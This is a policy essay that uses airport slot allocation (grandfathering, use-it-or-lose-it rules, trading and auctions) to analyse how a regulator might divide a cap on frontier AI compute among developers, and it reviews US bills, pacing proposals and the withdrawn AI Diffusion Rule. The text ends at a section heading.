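# How to Allocate Rationed Frontier AI Compute: Lessons from Airport Slots

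## What is an airport slot, and what would a permit for frontier compute be?

Frontier compute is the computing power used to train and develop the most capable AI models. If a government capped the total, someone would have to decide how much each developer gets, and a developer that got too little could not build a competitive model. Busy airports have had a similar problem for more than fifty years, because airlines want to land more flights than the airports can take. Regulators and airlines have tried rationing landings by past use, by tests of whether holders use their landing rights, by trading, by lottery and, on a few occasions, by auction.

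An airport slot is permission to use a congested airport for a take-off or landing at a set time on a set date. A permit for frontier compute would be the right to use a stated amount of that compute in a stated period. Suppose a regulator has already set a cap on frontier compute and now has to divide it into permits. Dividing it badly could undermine even a good cap. Whether a cap is wise and how high it should be are separate questions.

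### Why some airports have slots

Most airports do not need slots. The standard rules are the *Worldwide Airport Slot Guidelines* (2020), published by the trade associations of airports (ACI) and airlines (IATA) with the association of slot coordinators (WWACG). They sort airports into three levels. At Level 1, capacity is generally adequate at all times. At Level 2, some hours or weeks may be congested, and a facilitator asks airlines to shift their flights a little. Airlines can refuse, but if they do, the airport may end up at Level 3. At Level 3, demand is well above capacity, capacity cannot be expanded in the short term, and voluntary changes have not solved the problem. With few exceptions, an airline may not land or take off at a Level 3 airport without a slot from an independent coordinator.

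In summer 2025 there were 215 such airports, according to IATA's *Worldwide Airport Slots Fact Sheet* (2025), and about 43% of the world's passengers depart from one. Authorities move an average of nine more airports into Level 2 or Level 3 each year.

Government rules can limit slots, as can a lack of physical space. ACI, IATA and WWACG classify airports as Level 3 where government conditions make it impossible to meet demand, and ACI lists noise restrictions alongside runways, parking stands and terminals as limits on an airport's capacity. Heathrow is the best-known case. Its limit of 480,000 flights a year is a condition of the planning permission for Terminal 5, and politicians could raise or lower it without building more runway. A cap on compute would also be a policy choice.

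ACI, IATA and WWACG regard slot coordination as an interim solution until the airport expands, whereas a regulator that capped compute for safety would want the limit to bind and would not be planning to expand capacity. Rules that the aviation industry designed to get the most flights out of a fixed capacity could therefore have some unwelcome effects when applied to compute.

### One series through one season

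Airlines mostly hold slots in series. A series is a set of slots at the same time on the same weekday through a season, so a daily arrival takes seven series. Each series must have at least five slots. From 2027 the minimum rises to seven for summer seasons, except in the UK and Europe, according to *Guidance to Historic Determination at Level 3 Airports* (2026) by Airport Coordination Limited (ACL), the slot coordinator for Heathrow and eight other British airports.

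If an airline landed at Heathrow at 13:30 every Monday in summer 2026 and wants to do the same in 2027, the process starts before the first summer season is over. ACL's *Change of WASG Definition of Series from NS27* (2026) gives the dates (WASG stands for the Worldwide Airport Slot Guidelines, and NS27 for the northern summer of 2027). By 14 September 2026, ACL had to send each airline its assessment of which series the airline had used enough to keep. The airline had until 1 October to dispute the assessment and until 8 October to apply for all the slots it wanted in summer 2027, both old and new. The airport has to declare its capacity for the season at least a week before applications close.

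The coordinator then fills the schedule in a fixed order, starting by giving unchanged series to the airlines that already had them. The remaining slots and any newly created ones form the slot pool, half of which goes to new entrants if enough of them apply. When requests still conflict, ACI, IATA and WWACG list further considerations "in no particular order", including time on the waiting list, competition and the environment, which leaves the coordinator a fair amount of discretion.

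Airlines learn the result in early November and can try to improve on it at the slot conference later that month. The conference dates from 1948, meets twice a year and, by IATA's count, now attracts more than 1,300 delegates. By mid-January an airline must return any series of slots it does not intend to fly. The slots it holds on the night of 31 January become the baseline against which the coordinator measures its use.

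The season opens in late March and runs for 31 weeks. The airline must land on at least 25 of its 31 Mondays to pass the 80% usage test and claim the same series the following summer. Otherwise, the series goes back to the pool. ACL also checks whether airlines fly at the times it gave them. Under ACL's *Guidance on Slot Allocation and Slot Monitoring* (2026), repeated and intentional misuse of slots at British airports can lead to financial sanctions.

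The guidelines are not a treaty, and national regulations take precedence over them. The UK and the EU have their own slot regulations, but many authorities treat the guidelines as the industry standard, and some have copied passages into law. Who writes them has been contentious. The airline industry drew up the original version in the 1970s, and airports got a formal share in the work only with the creation of the Worldwide Airport Slot Board, which IATA's *The Evolution of the Slot Guidelines* (2023) dates to 2019. Airports, airlines and coordinators have equal numbers of seats on the board, which must agree to every change. ACI still complains that the founding principles have not kept pace with the industry. IATA, an association of slot holders, unsurprisingly considers the guidelines imperfect but the best long-term solution available. A compute regulator that let the leading developers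 draft its handbook would presumably face a similar dispute.

Four rules matter most for the comparison:

- Under grandfathering, a right goes to whoever held or used it before; airlines call the result historic precedence.
- Under a use-it-or-lose-it rule, a holder that leaves too much of a series unused forfeits it for the next season.
- Secondary trading allows holders to sell, lease or swap slots among themselves after the first allocation.
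- In an auction, the authority sells the slots to the highest bidders in the first place.

### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

In a training run, a developer passes enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The size of the run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured separately, in operations per second. The totals are large enough to need scientific notation, in which 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

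FLOP appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate the number before a run begins, others can verify it afterwards, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. California and New York use 10^26, ten times as much. A developer that crosses one of these thresholds takes on duties, such as reporting, but the thresholds don't limit how much compute it may use.

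A permit system would need a firmer definition of what to count, because no agreed standard exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that most estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, the large run that gives a model its general knowledge, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The EU counts the compute used for everything that enhances the model before release. The gap between the two is large. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, includes an estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on research and experiments rather than on final training runs. If permits covered only final runs, most of the activity would fall outside the cap, which is why frontier compute should be defined to include development as well as training.

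A fixed cap on compute would also loosen as algorithms improve. According to estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that pace held, a permit for 10^26 FLOP would allow as much capability in three years as a permit for 16 times that amount allows today. The regulator would have to keep revising the cap, and each revision would reopen the question of who gets how much.

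### How many developers, and how much each

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

Those counts are certainly out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold will therefore soon cover many models. Far fewer use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The historical median is three a year, and the same projection reaches only 11 in 2030, so a permit system aimed at the frontier would have very few applicants.

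Epoch AI's estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025 are the best public figures on how compute is divided among them. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match the computing power of a developer's mix of chips. The last column gives each developer's share of the sum of the five central estimates.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
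|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

A regulator could not copy the figures in the last column directly onto permits. They cover all the compute a developer uses, including inference, which means running finished models for customers. Inference took about half of OpenAI's total in 2025. Other developers may split their compute differently, so the ranking for frontier compute alone could be different. The figures also leave out Chinese developers, because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American ones so far.

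The shares also change quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, some 300,000 H100-equivalents. (xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the table lists it as SpaceXAI.) That is about half of the compute SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. A regulator that allocated permits by past use would allocate noticeably different shares depending on which month it measured.

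The same deal illustrates the difference between using compute and owning it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute. Permits would have to go to the developer that uses the chips, much as a slot goes to the airline and not to the firm that leases it the aircraft. A cap on frontier compute would cover only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest goes to smaller developers and to uses such as the recommender systems behind social media feeds.

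### Licences and permits

Aviation separates permission to fly a route from permission to use a busy airport at a particular time, a distinction that a compute regulator might be tempted to drop. An airline needs an operating licence, and to fly between countries it also needs traffic rights, which governments exchange in bilateral agreements. ACI, IATA and WWACG treat slot allocation as independent of traffic rights, so an airline can hold the licence and the traffic rights and still not get a landing time at Heathrow because the airport is full.

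A licence would officially recognise that a developer is fit to train frontier models, regardless of how much compute it uses. Permits would determine how much compute it could use for that training. A licensed developer could still be unable to train because no permits were left, and a developer without a licence could not use any permits it held for training.

Issuing one document for both safety approval and compute allocation would be simpler but probably a mistake. If a regulator turned a newcomer away for lack of capacity, people could think the newcomer had failed a safety review. It seems worse that the regulator would have a strong reason to find an incumbent safe if withdrawing its approval also took a fifth of the country's frontier compute out of use. Separate documents also allow different people to do the two jobs. Assessing whether a developer can control its models takes technical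 expertise and a good deal of judgement, while dividing a fixed quantity of compute under published rules mainly requires independence. Slot coordinators must be functionally and financially independent of any single interested party, and a body that allocates compute would need at least as much independence from developers.

### Why not copy carbon markets?

Carbon trading is the more familiar model. A government caps emissions, and each firm must hold an allowance for every tonne it emits. This is closer to compute than airport slots are, because the cap is deliberate and the units are interchangeable. Tonnes of carbon are interchangeable, and FLOPs more or less are too, but a slot at seven on a Monday morning can't simply be swapped for one at two in the afternoon.

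But a scheme like the European Union's has thousands of permit holders in many industries, and a cement works gains nothing when a power station runs short of allowances. The airlines that want slots at a full airport, however, compete with each other for passengers. An incumbent may find a slot worth having purely because it keeps a rival from having it, a tactic called foreclosure. The temptation would presumably be stronger among frontier AI developers, since there are around five of them and they all sell similar products.

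Airlines and developers also need their rights in large blocks. A factory that is a hundred tonnes short of carbon allowances can buy exactly that amount. But a daily return flight needs 14 slot series, an arrival and a departure for each day of the week, and an airline with only 13 cannot run it every day. Likewise, a developer with permits for a tenth of a frontier training run cannot train a frontier model with them. Small amounts of leftover slots or compute may therefore be worth very little to a newcomer.

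Airlines also have alternatives that AI developers may lack, which weakens the slot comparison. An airline that cannot get into Heathrow can fly somewhere else, and ACI, IATA and WWACG advise airlines to know which other airports could take their flights. Under a national cap on compute, a developer refused a permit would have to go to another country. Under a worldwide cap, it would have no alternative, and a refusal would harm it far more than it harms an airline.

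### Entrenchment, entry and safety

Three effects matter most in judging each way of dividing the cap. The first is entrenchment, or whether incumbents keep the shares they had when the cap began, however they perform afterwards. The second is entry, or whether a capable developer with no holdings can get enough compute for a frontier training run, and how many years it must wait. Access on paper is not enough, just as a few slots at hours when an airline can't sell the flights are of little use to it. The third is safety, or whether the rule rewards developers for taking care or pushes them to train more, or sooner, than they otherwise would.

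Airports provide decades of evidence on how incumbents become entrenched and how new airlines enter, but much less on safety. Licensing authorities, not slot coordinators, assess whether an airline is safe. The objectives that ACI, IATA and WWACG set for slot coordination concern consumers, competition, reliable schedules and congestion. The airport record can show how companies behave when a rule makes it profitable to use more of a scarce right than they need, or to hold it without using it. The effect of such behaviour on the safety of AI models has to be inferred.

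## Which laws and proposals would limit frontier compute?

As of December 2026, no American or European law limits how much compute a developer may train with. Several bills in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and one draft would also let it limit what goes into developing them. Published summaries of these bills mention neither a national cap nor a rule for dividing one among developers. The most detailed plan for restricting compute, from a research group outside government, would leave every developer the same small percentage of its compute. The US government came closest to rationing AI compute with a January 2025 export rule that set chip quotas for most countries. The next administration withdrew the rule before the quotas took effect.

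### When a limit creates something to divide

Much of the American debate in 2026 has been about "pacing" AI, which means choosing how fast it develops and slowing it down when institutions cannot keep up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what this would mean in practice and sorts the options into three kinds. Safety gates require a developer to meet a safety standard before continuing. Speed limits cap progress over a given period. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, used to improve AI.

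Of these, only an input limit would directly give a regulator compute to divide, and only if it fixes the total. If an airport allowed each airline 50 landings a day and had room for all of them, a new airline would take nothing from the others, and the airport would not need a coordinator. Similarly, a ceiling on each developer or each training run can be strict without making developers compete for permits. They compete when the total is fixed, because each permit then leaves less compute for other developers.

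### The bills in Congress

The four bills below mostly set safety conditions that AI models must meet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | What it would limit | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Deployment inside or outside the company, growth in capabilities, inputs to development | The Commerce Secretary and CAISI, a federal AI testing body |
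| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Models the government judges dangerous | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced development until rules exist | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting compute. Two Democratic representatives, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are writing it with a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Jacobs's office published the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to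 meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

One clause of the draft goes further than a safety gate by letting CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Hashim and colleagues call the draft the first bill to tackle pacing directly. They think the clause, together with a requirement for human oversight, would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Compute is the obvious input to limit, though "inputs" could also cover data or staff.

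The wording suggests separate bounds for each company and no national total. A company might propose its own bounds for CAISI to accept, or CAISI might dictate them. Either way, CAISI would need some basis for the numbers. It could give every developer the same amount, a percentage of what each uses today, or more to those that seem safer. The quoted clause would allow any of these, though their effects on competition would be very different. A developer unhappy with its bound would have reason to complain about a rival's, but it would not gain compute if CAISI cut the rival's.

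Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, based on checks by independent verification organisations. Schiff had already praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The Act would license models, whereas the compute regime described earlier would license developers. By the time a developer seeks approval to release a finished model, it has already used the compute. The risk of refusal might make it more careful about what it trains, but a developer with a release licence could train as many further models as it could afford.

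Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. The version she and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, for which more detail is available, covered any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that total includes the original training run and later substantial modifications, so it seems to leave out the experiments that take up much of a developer's research compute.

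The July version placed the heaviest duties on developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies meet these thresholds. These companies would presumably receive most of any rationed compute. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. An order restricting development could perhaps limit compute, but it would respond to an imminent catastrophic risk rather than set a standing allocation.

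*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further and permanently ban superintelligence. It defines superintelligence to include systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than the word suggests. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the rules could face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

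During the pause, developers could not use any compute for advanced development, so there would be none to allocate. Afterwards, they would need the agency's permission to work on advanced AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The head of the agency would define "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology changed. The agency could approve every developer that met its standards, or it could approve only a few, which would ration compute without an explicit rationing rule.

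Some Republicans also support federal control. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy for systems above a compute threshold (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a further draft, which would also override state AI laws. These proposals are gates too, although the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would use compute to decide which developers must pass through.

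None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) said in September, when Republicans controlled Congress, that the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass, and noted that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. His position may have softened, since Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what his administration already does. But the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in the first half of 2027, CAISI probably could not set any bounds until the second half of 2028.

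### Seventy per cent for customers, 25% for safety

Some of the pressure for pacing has come from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A government could agree to this request for tools without capping anything. By November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

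A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published proposals it calls tentative in *How to pace the US frontier*. It suggests a temporary pause, followed by a rule on how companies divide their compute. Each frontier company would have to use at least 70% for inference for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. At most 5% would remain for making models more capable, including training runs, experiments and the AI systems that assist with research.

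The customer share lets companies keep earning money while they do less development. But a company could use customers to help with training, for example by having an outside firm generate training data with the company's model and then buying the data. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check that the compute claimed for customers went to customers.

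The safety share is harder to enforce. Much research improves both safety and capabilities, and a company knows far better than a regulator which it is doing. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish all results from their safety compute, and nearly all the code. A company that used that compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Companies could also meet the safety share by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

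Companies will not want to run safety experiments on their best models if publishing the code would reveal how those models work. The AI Futures Project says it is unsure how much to exempt. It would start the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities, and raise it towards 25% once the arrangement seemed to work. In its modelling, it assumes that the safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective allowance is closer to 10%.

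The minimums would apply in full around the time AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Group members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The government would measure the capabilities of internal models and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast. As an alternative, the group suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Eventually it would prefer to limit each company's assessed risk, which is related to the idea of requiring more permits from riskier developers for the same compute.

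### Why a uniform percentage keeps the ranking

Under these minimums, each developer may use 5% of its chips for capability work, so its share of the industry's total allowance equals its share of the industry's chips. Any other uniform percentage would give the same result.

Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI at 1,743,000 H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI at 615,000. OpenAI would therefore have about 87,000 for capability work and SpaceXAI about 31,000, so OpenAI would still have 2.8 times as much. All five developers in Epoch AI's table would keep the same shares. This closely resembles grandfathering, although the regulator would not have to issue permits or mention past use.

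Companies would keep their proportions of total compute, but their proportions of frontier compute could change a good deal on the first day. Suppose two companies have a million chips each, and one uses 600,000 for development while the other uses 300,000 and serves more customers. Both would drop to 50,000 chips for development. The first would lose its lead, and the second would barely have to change its business.

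The rule's effect would also depend on whose chips count. Google DeepMind's allowance would be much larger if a regulator counted all of Google's computers, including those that run its other services. Google might then find the 70% requirement either trivial or impossible to meet, depending on who counted as an outside customer. Although the rule seems to treat everyone alike, these definitions would leave plenty of room for legal disputes.

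Unlike grandfathering, the percentage would let shares change later. A developer could get one more chip for capability work by acquiring 20 chips, if it found customers for 14 of them and did publishable safety research on five. This favors developers that can raise money and sell AI services over a newcomer with a good research team and no product. To match SpaceXAI's allowance, the newcomer would need 615,000 chips and enough customers to keep about 430,000 of them in use. If the rules applied only to companies already at the frontier, a newcomer might escape the requirement for a while, but it would face it at about the time it became a serious competitor.

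For the same reason, the minimums do not set a fixed cap. Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so reducing the rest to 5% of the total would cut it roughly tenfold. But OpenAI's computing power had grown about seventeenfold in two years, and at that pace its development compute would return to its old level after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project's answer is to make the percentages adjustable, though the government would have to keep tightening them on companies that had just spent heavily on chips. The group lists absolute limits and taxes as alternatives but does not work them out.

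There is still a good argument for uniformity. The AI Futures Project points out that a government could not easily use a uniform percentage to punish a company it disliked, but could pressure the people who judge each company's risk. Slot coordinators have a fair amount of discretion, and the sums at stake in frontier AI are much larger. Depending on how much one trusts the officials, a rule that entrenches incumbents but leaves officials little to decide might be better than a fairer one that they can manipulate.

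### An early draft treaty with a ceiling on each model

The phrase "compute cap" has a quite different meaning in an international treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. Under its main provision, a global compute cap, countries would prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Countries would declare where they kept large concentrations of advanced hardware. They would also meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, because better algorithms would make a given amount of compute more dangerous.

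This ceiling applied to each system separately. The draft did not limit how many systems a developer could train below the ceiling, or how much compute the world used in total, so there was no total for countries or companies to divide. The ceiling would have been unusually favorable to new developers, because holding a million chips is much less of an advantage when no one may use them for a large training run, although a rich developer could still run many more experiments.

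The draft was also extremely strict. Its ceiling was a tenth of the EU's present threshold, and every model in Epoch AI's mid-2025 count was well over it. It banned possessing models above the ceiling as well as developing them, so countries that joined after those models appeared would have had to get rid of them. Several 2026 proposals seem designed to avoid such a requirement by leaving existing models in service and slowing the arrival of new ones.

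### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued detailed rules for dividing AI compute among countries, rather than among frontier developers. These rules, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, controlled exports of advanced AI chips regardless of how buyers planned to use them. Their aim was to keep the most powerful computing in the United States and allied countries, and out of China's reach.

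The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could import chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained largely barred. Most other countries each received a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips for 2025 to 2027, which a government could double by signing an agreement with the United States. India had the same basic quota as Malta. Giving such unequal countries equal quotas was nearly the opposite of grandfathering, but not obviously better, since it left some short and gave others more than they could use.

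The Commerce Department would have presumed in favour of granting export licences until a country's quota ran out, and then refused them. That would have favoured whoever applied first. A company that took longer to arrange its financing could have missed out, however good its plans were. Airlines avoid this race because they all apply for slots by the same deadline.

A buyer could import up to about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, and these did not count against the national quota. This exemption for small orders would have spared most universities and small companies the paperwork. A permit system could easily copy it, since such a system is meant to control a handful of very large developers. The usual risk is that a large buyer splits its order among many small companies, so the regulator has to know who is behind each one.

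Large companies had another way around the quotas, through authorisations for individual firms that met security standards:

- A company based in the United States or a close ally could obtain a universal authorisation. It could then place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one quota country, provided that at least 75% stayed in the United States and allied countries. An American company also had to keep at least half at home.
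- A company based in one of the quota countries could seek a national authorisation, which allowed it up to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

Like the AI Futures Project's minimums, the universal authorisation would have favoured large companies. The largest could have built the most abroad, because 7% of a giant cloud company's capacity is far more than 7% of a small competitor's. For the companies that build data centres, these exceptions would have mattered more than the quotas, even if the quotas treated countries equally.

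We can't know how well any of this would have worked, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The last complaint is likely to come up under any explicit allocation, because everyone who gets a small share can see it and blame the government that set it.

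### The case against any cap

Some opponents think slowing down at all is a mistake. Their best-known arguments are that it would hand the lead to China and that regulation protects the incumbents it is meant to restrain. Leicht, who favours preparing for some forms of pacing, thinks a pause could be a blunder because a country might have to resume development later from a worse position. Chips could also accumulate during a long restriction, and companies would use them for development as soon as it ended. The AI Futures Project worries about this "dry tinder" in international agreements, which might last for years before someone broke them.

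Companies may also evade limits on compute. Leicht considers input limits fairly easy to game. The AI Futures Project accepts that even a rule devoting all compute to customers would leave loopholes, since companies might prepare data for later training runs and could keep making their models cheaper to run. If honest developers obeyed the rule and others found ways around it, the rule could shift the frontier towards the least scrupulous companies without slowing progress much.

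A further objection is that companies may do some of this without a law. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to inference. Leicht reports a similar view from David Sacks, who is sceptical of runaway AI self-improvement and wants companies to spend more of their compute on good products. But a company that shifts compute because inference is more profitable can shift it back when a rival gets ahead, which is when a limit would matter.

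The reply to those who oppose any limit is partly political. Leicht expects governments to try pacing soon, after more incidents or more alarm about AI systems that improve themselves, whether or not anyone has a good plan. Without a prepared method, they might shut down a laboratory or two, ban new models, or order companies to give all their compute to customers. An industry that wants to avoid a crackdown might therefore do well to accept a milder limit first. This is a persuasive argument for preparing, but it is no reason to think a cap would make AI safer.

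The AI Futures Project bases its case for a domestic limit on its forecast that AI could soon speed up AI research faster than people can manage the risks. It also argues that the limit is reversible, because the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. Readers who doubt the forecast will see much less reason to accept a limit. Some of the group's members think aggressive pacing would clearly be good today, while others consider it neutral or only slightly good. They all support a moderate trial now, in particular a safety minimum of 5 to 20%.

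If a government acted in a hurry, it would probably have no time to work out how to divide compute fairly. It would have some idea of how much each developer was already using, and a limit based on those figures would be the easiest to impose and the least likely to provoke the largest companies.

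## Should developers already at the frontier keep their share?

Developers already at the frontier should probably keep most of their share when a cap on compute begins, but on terms that reduce it every year. Grandfathering, the airport rule that lets holders keep what they have, makes a cap easier to introduce because the most powerful companies lose least. At full airports, it has also left almost no slots for anyone else. When the Dutch government tried to cut flights at Schiphol, airlines' historic rights helped turn the cut into a four-year dispute.

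### How a season's use becomes a permanent right

An airline that passes the usage test with its 13:30 Monday series in summer 2026 can keep the series for 2027, and it can renew the right each year by passing again. The right has no end date, and nobody asks whether another airline would make better use of the time. The British Department for Transport's *Airport slot reform* (2023), a consultation on changing the rules, describes such an airline as keeping the series "in perpetuity".

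ACNL's *Definition of series and determination of historic entitlements* (2026), the policy of the Dutch slot coordinator, lets an airline change the destination, the aircraft or the number of seats during the season without losing its claim to the slots. A compute permit on similar terms would let a developer earn its share with a modest model and later use it for a much riskier one.

A coordinator can hand out only the slots that previous holders leave. When Britain's present rules took effect in 1993, demand at its airports was below capacity, so new airlines could get slots even at airports that are now full. Traffic then grew and the pool of unclaimed slots emptied. By 2023, according to the Department for Transport, coordinators were allocating about 92% of slots at coordinated British airports by historic rights. The figure was about 98% at Gatwick and more than 99% at Heathrow.

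If past holders kept 99% of Heathrow's slots for summer 2026, the remaining 1% would be enough for fewer than seven daily return flights, and new entrants would be entitled to half of it. ACL's *UK Alleviation Related to Fuel Situation as at 10 July 2027* (2026) lists 290,677 slots there for the season, and a daily return flight uses 420 of them. The Department for Transport notes that large numbers of slots often become available only when an airline goes bankrupt. In its *Review of the Traffic Distribution Rules 1991* (2026), the CAA, the British aviation regulator, expects that a newcomer to Heathrow or Gatwick would usually have to buy its slots from another airline.

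British Airways holds 51.4% of Heathrow's slots in ACL's list, the equivalent of 356 daily return flights. It and its sister airlines Aer Lingus, Iberia and Vueling together hold 56.4%. The next largest holder, Virgin Atlantic, has 4.6%, and 13 airlines each have the equivalent of one daily return flight. At Gatwick, easyJet's three carriers hold 45.6%. Frontier AI compute is less concentrated so far. OpenAI, the largest of the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates, had 28% of their combined compute at the end of 2025. Permanent grandfathering would fix developers' shares while the market is still changing.

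Airlines pay nothing for the slots the coordinator gives them. They do pay to land, but at a full airport with regulated charges they usually pay less than the slot is worth. As demand grows, the slot becomes more valuable even if its holder does nothing. Grant Thornton's *Slot Transaction Analysis to Estimate Economic Profit at Heathrow Airport* (2026) calculated that the buyers in eight sales would need extra profits of roughly £3.0 million to £11.3 million a year for ten years to justify the prices they paid, in most cases for one daily pair of slots. IAG, which owns British Airways, denies that airlines enjoy such a windfall. Its *Empirical Tests of the Starting Scarcity Rent Hypothesis at Heathrow* (2026) argues that the windfall does not show up in airlines' profits, their fares or how full their planes are.

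### The competition authority's advice

In 2018 the British government asked its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) how slot rules affected competition. The CMA's *Advice for DfT on competition impacts of airport slot allocation* (2018) concluded that the rules had made airlines' slot holdings rigid, which worsened the shortage of runway space and kept airlines from entering or expanding.

An airline that got its slots for free has little reason to give up one that it uses poorly. If it also has market power, it may hold on to the slot to keep competitors out. The CMA thought fixed holdings could also help established airlines coordinate with each other, because newcomers would find it harder to disrupt that coordination.

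The CMA took little reassurance from the rule reserving half the pool for new entrants, because it could produce many tiny operators that never grow large enough to challenge the leader, and a large airline group might later buy them along with their slots. The CMA thought it more important for smaller airlines to be able to expand quickly. A regulator that gave ten AI start-ups a little compute each could expect the same problems.

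Extra capacity would not necessarily reduce hoarding. Airlines at a very full airport barely compete, even if there are several of them. Expanding the airport makes competition possible, so an incumbent has more to gain by hoarding slots. Similarly, if a regulator loosened a compute cap and gave out the new permits in proportion to existing ones, the leading developers might become more eager to keep compute from rivals.

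The CMA considered the airlines' best defence, that one large carrier at a hub can offer connections that many small ones cannot. It accepted that this had some force but expected greater benefits from competition. Its advice rests on economic reasoning, and the CMA said it had not done a detailed empirical analysis. The advice is therefore useful for understanding how grandfathering could harm competition, but it is a poor guide to the size of the harm.

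The CMA repeated its position in *Airport slot allocation system reform* in 2024. As of May 2026, according to the CAA, the government still only intended to review the slot rules. A compute regulator should not assume it can introduce permanent rights now and reform them later.

### Continuity, investment and consent

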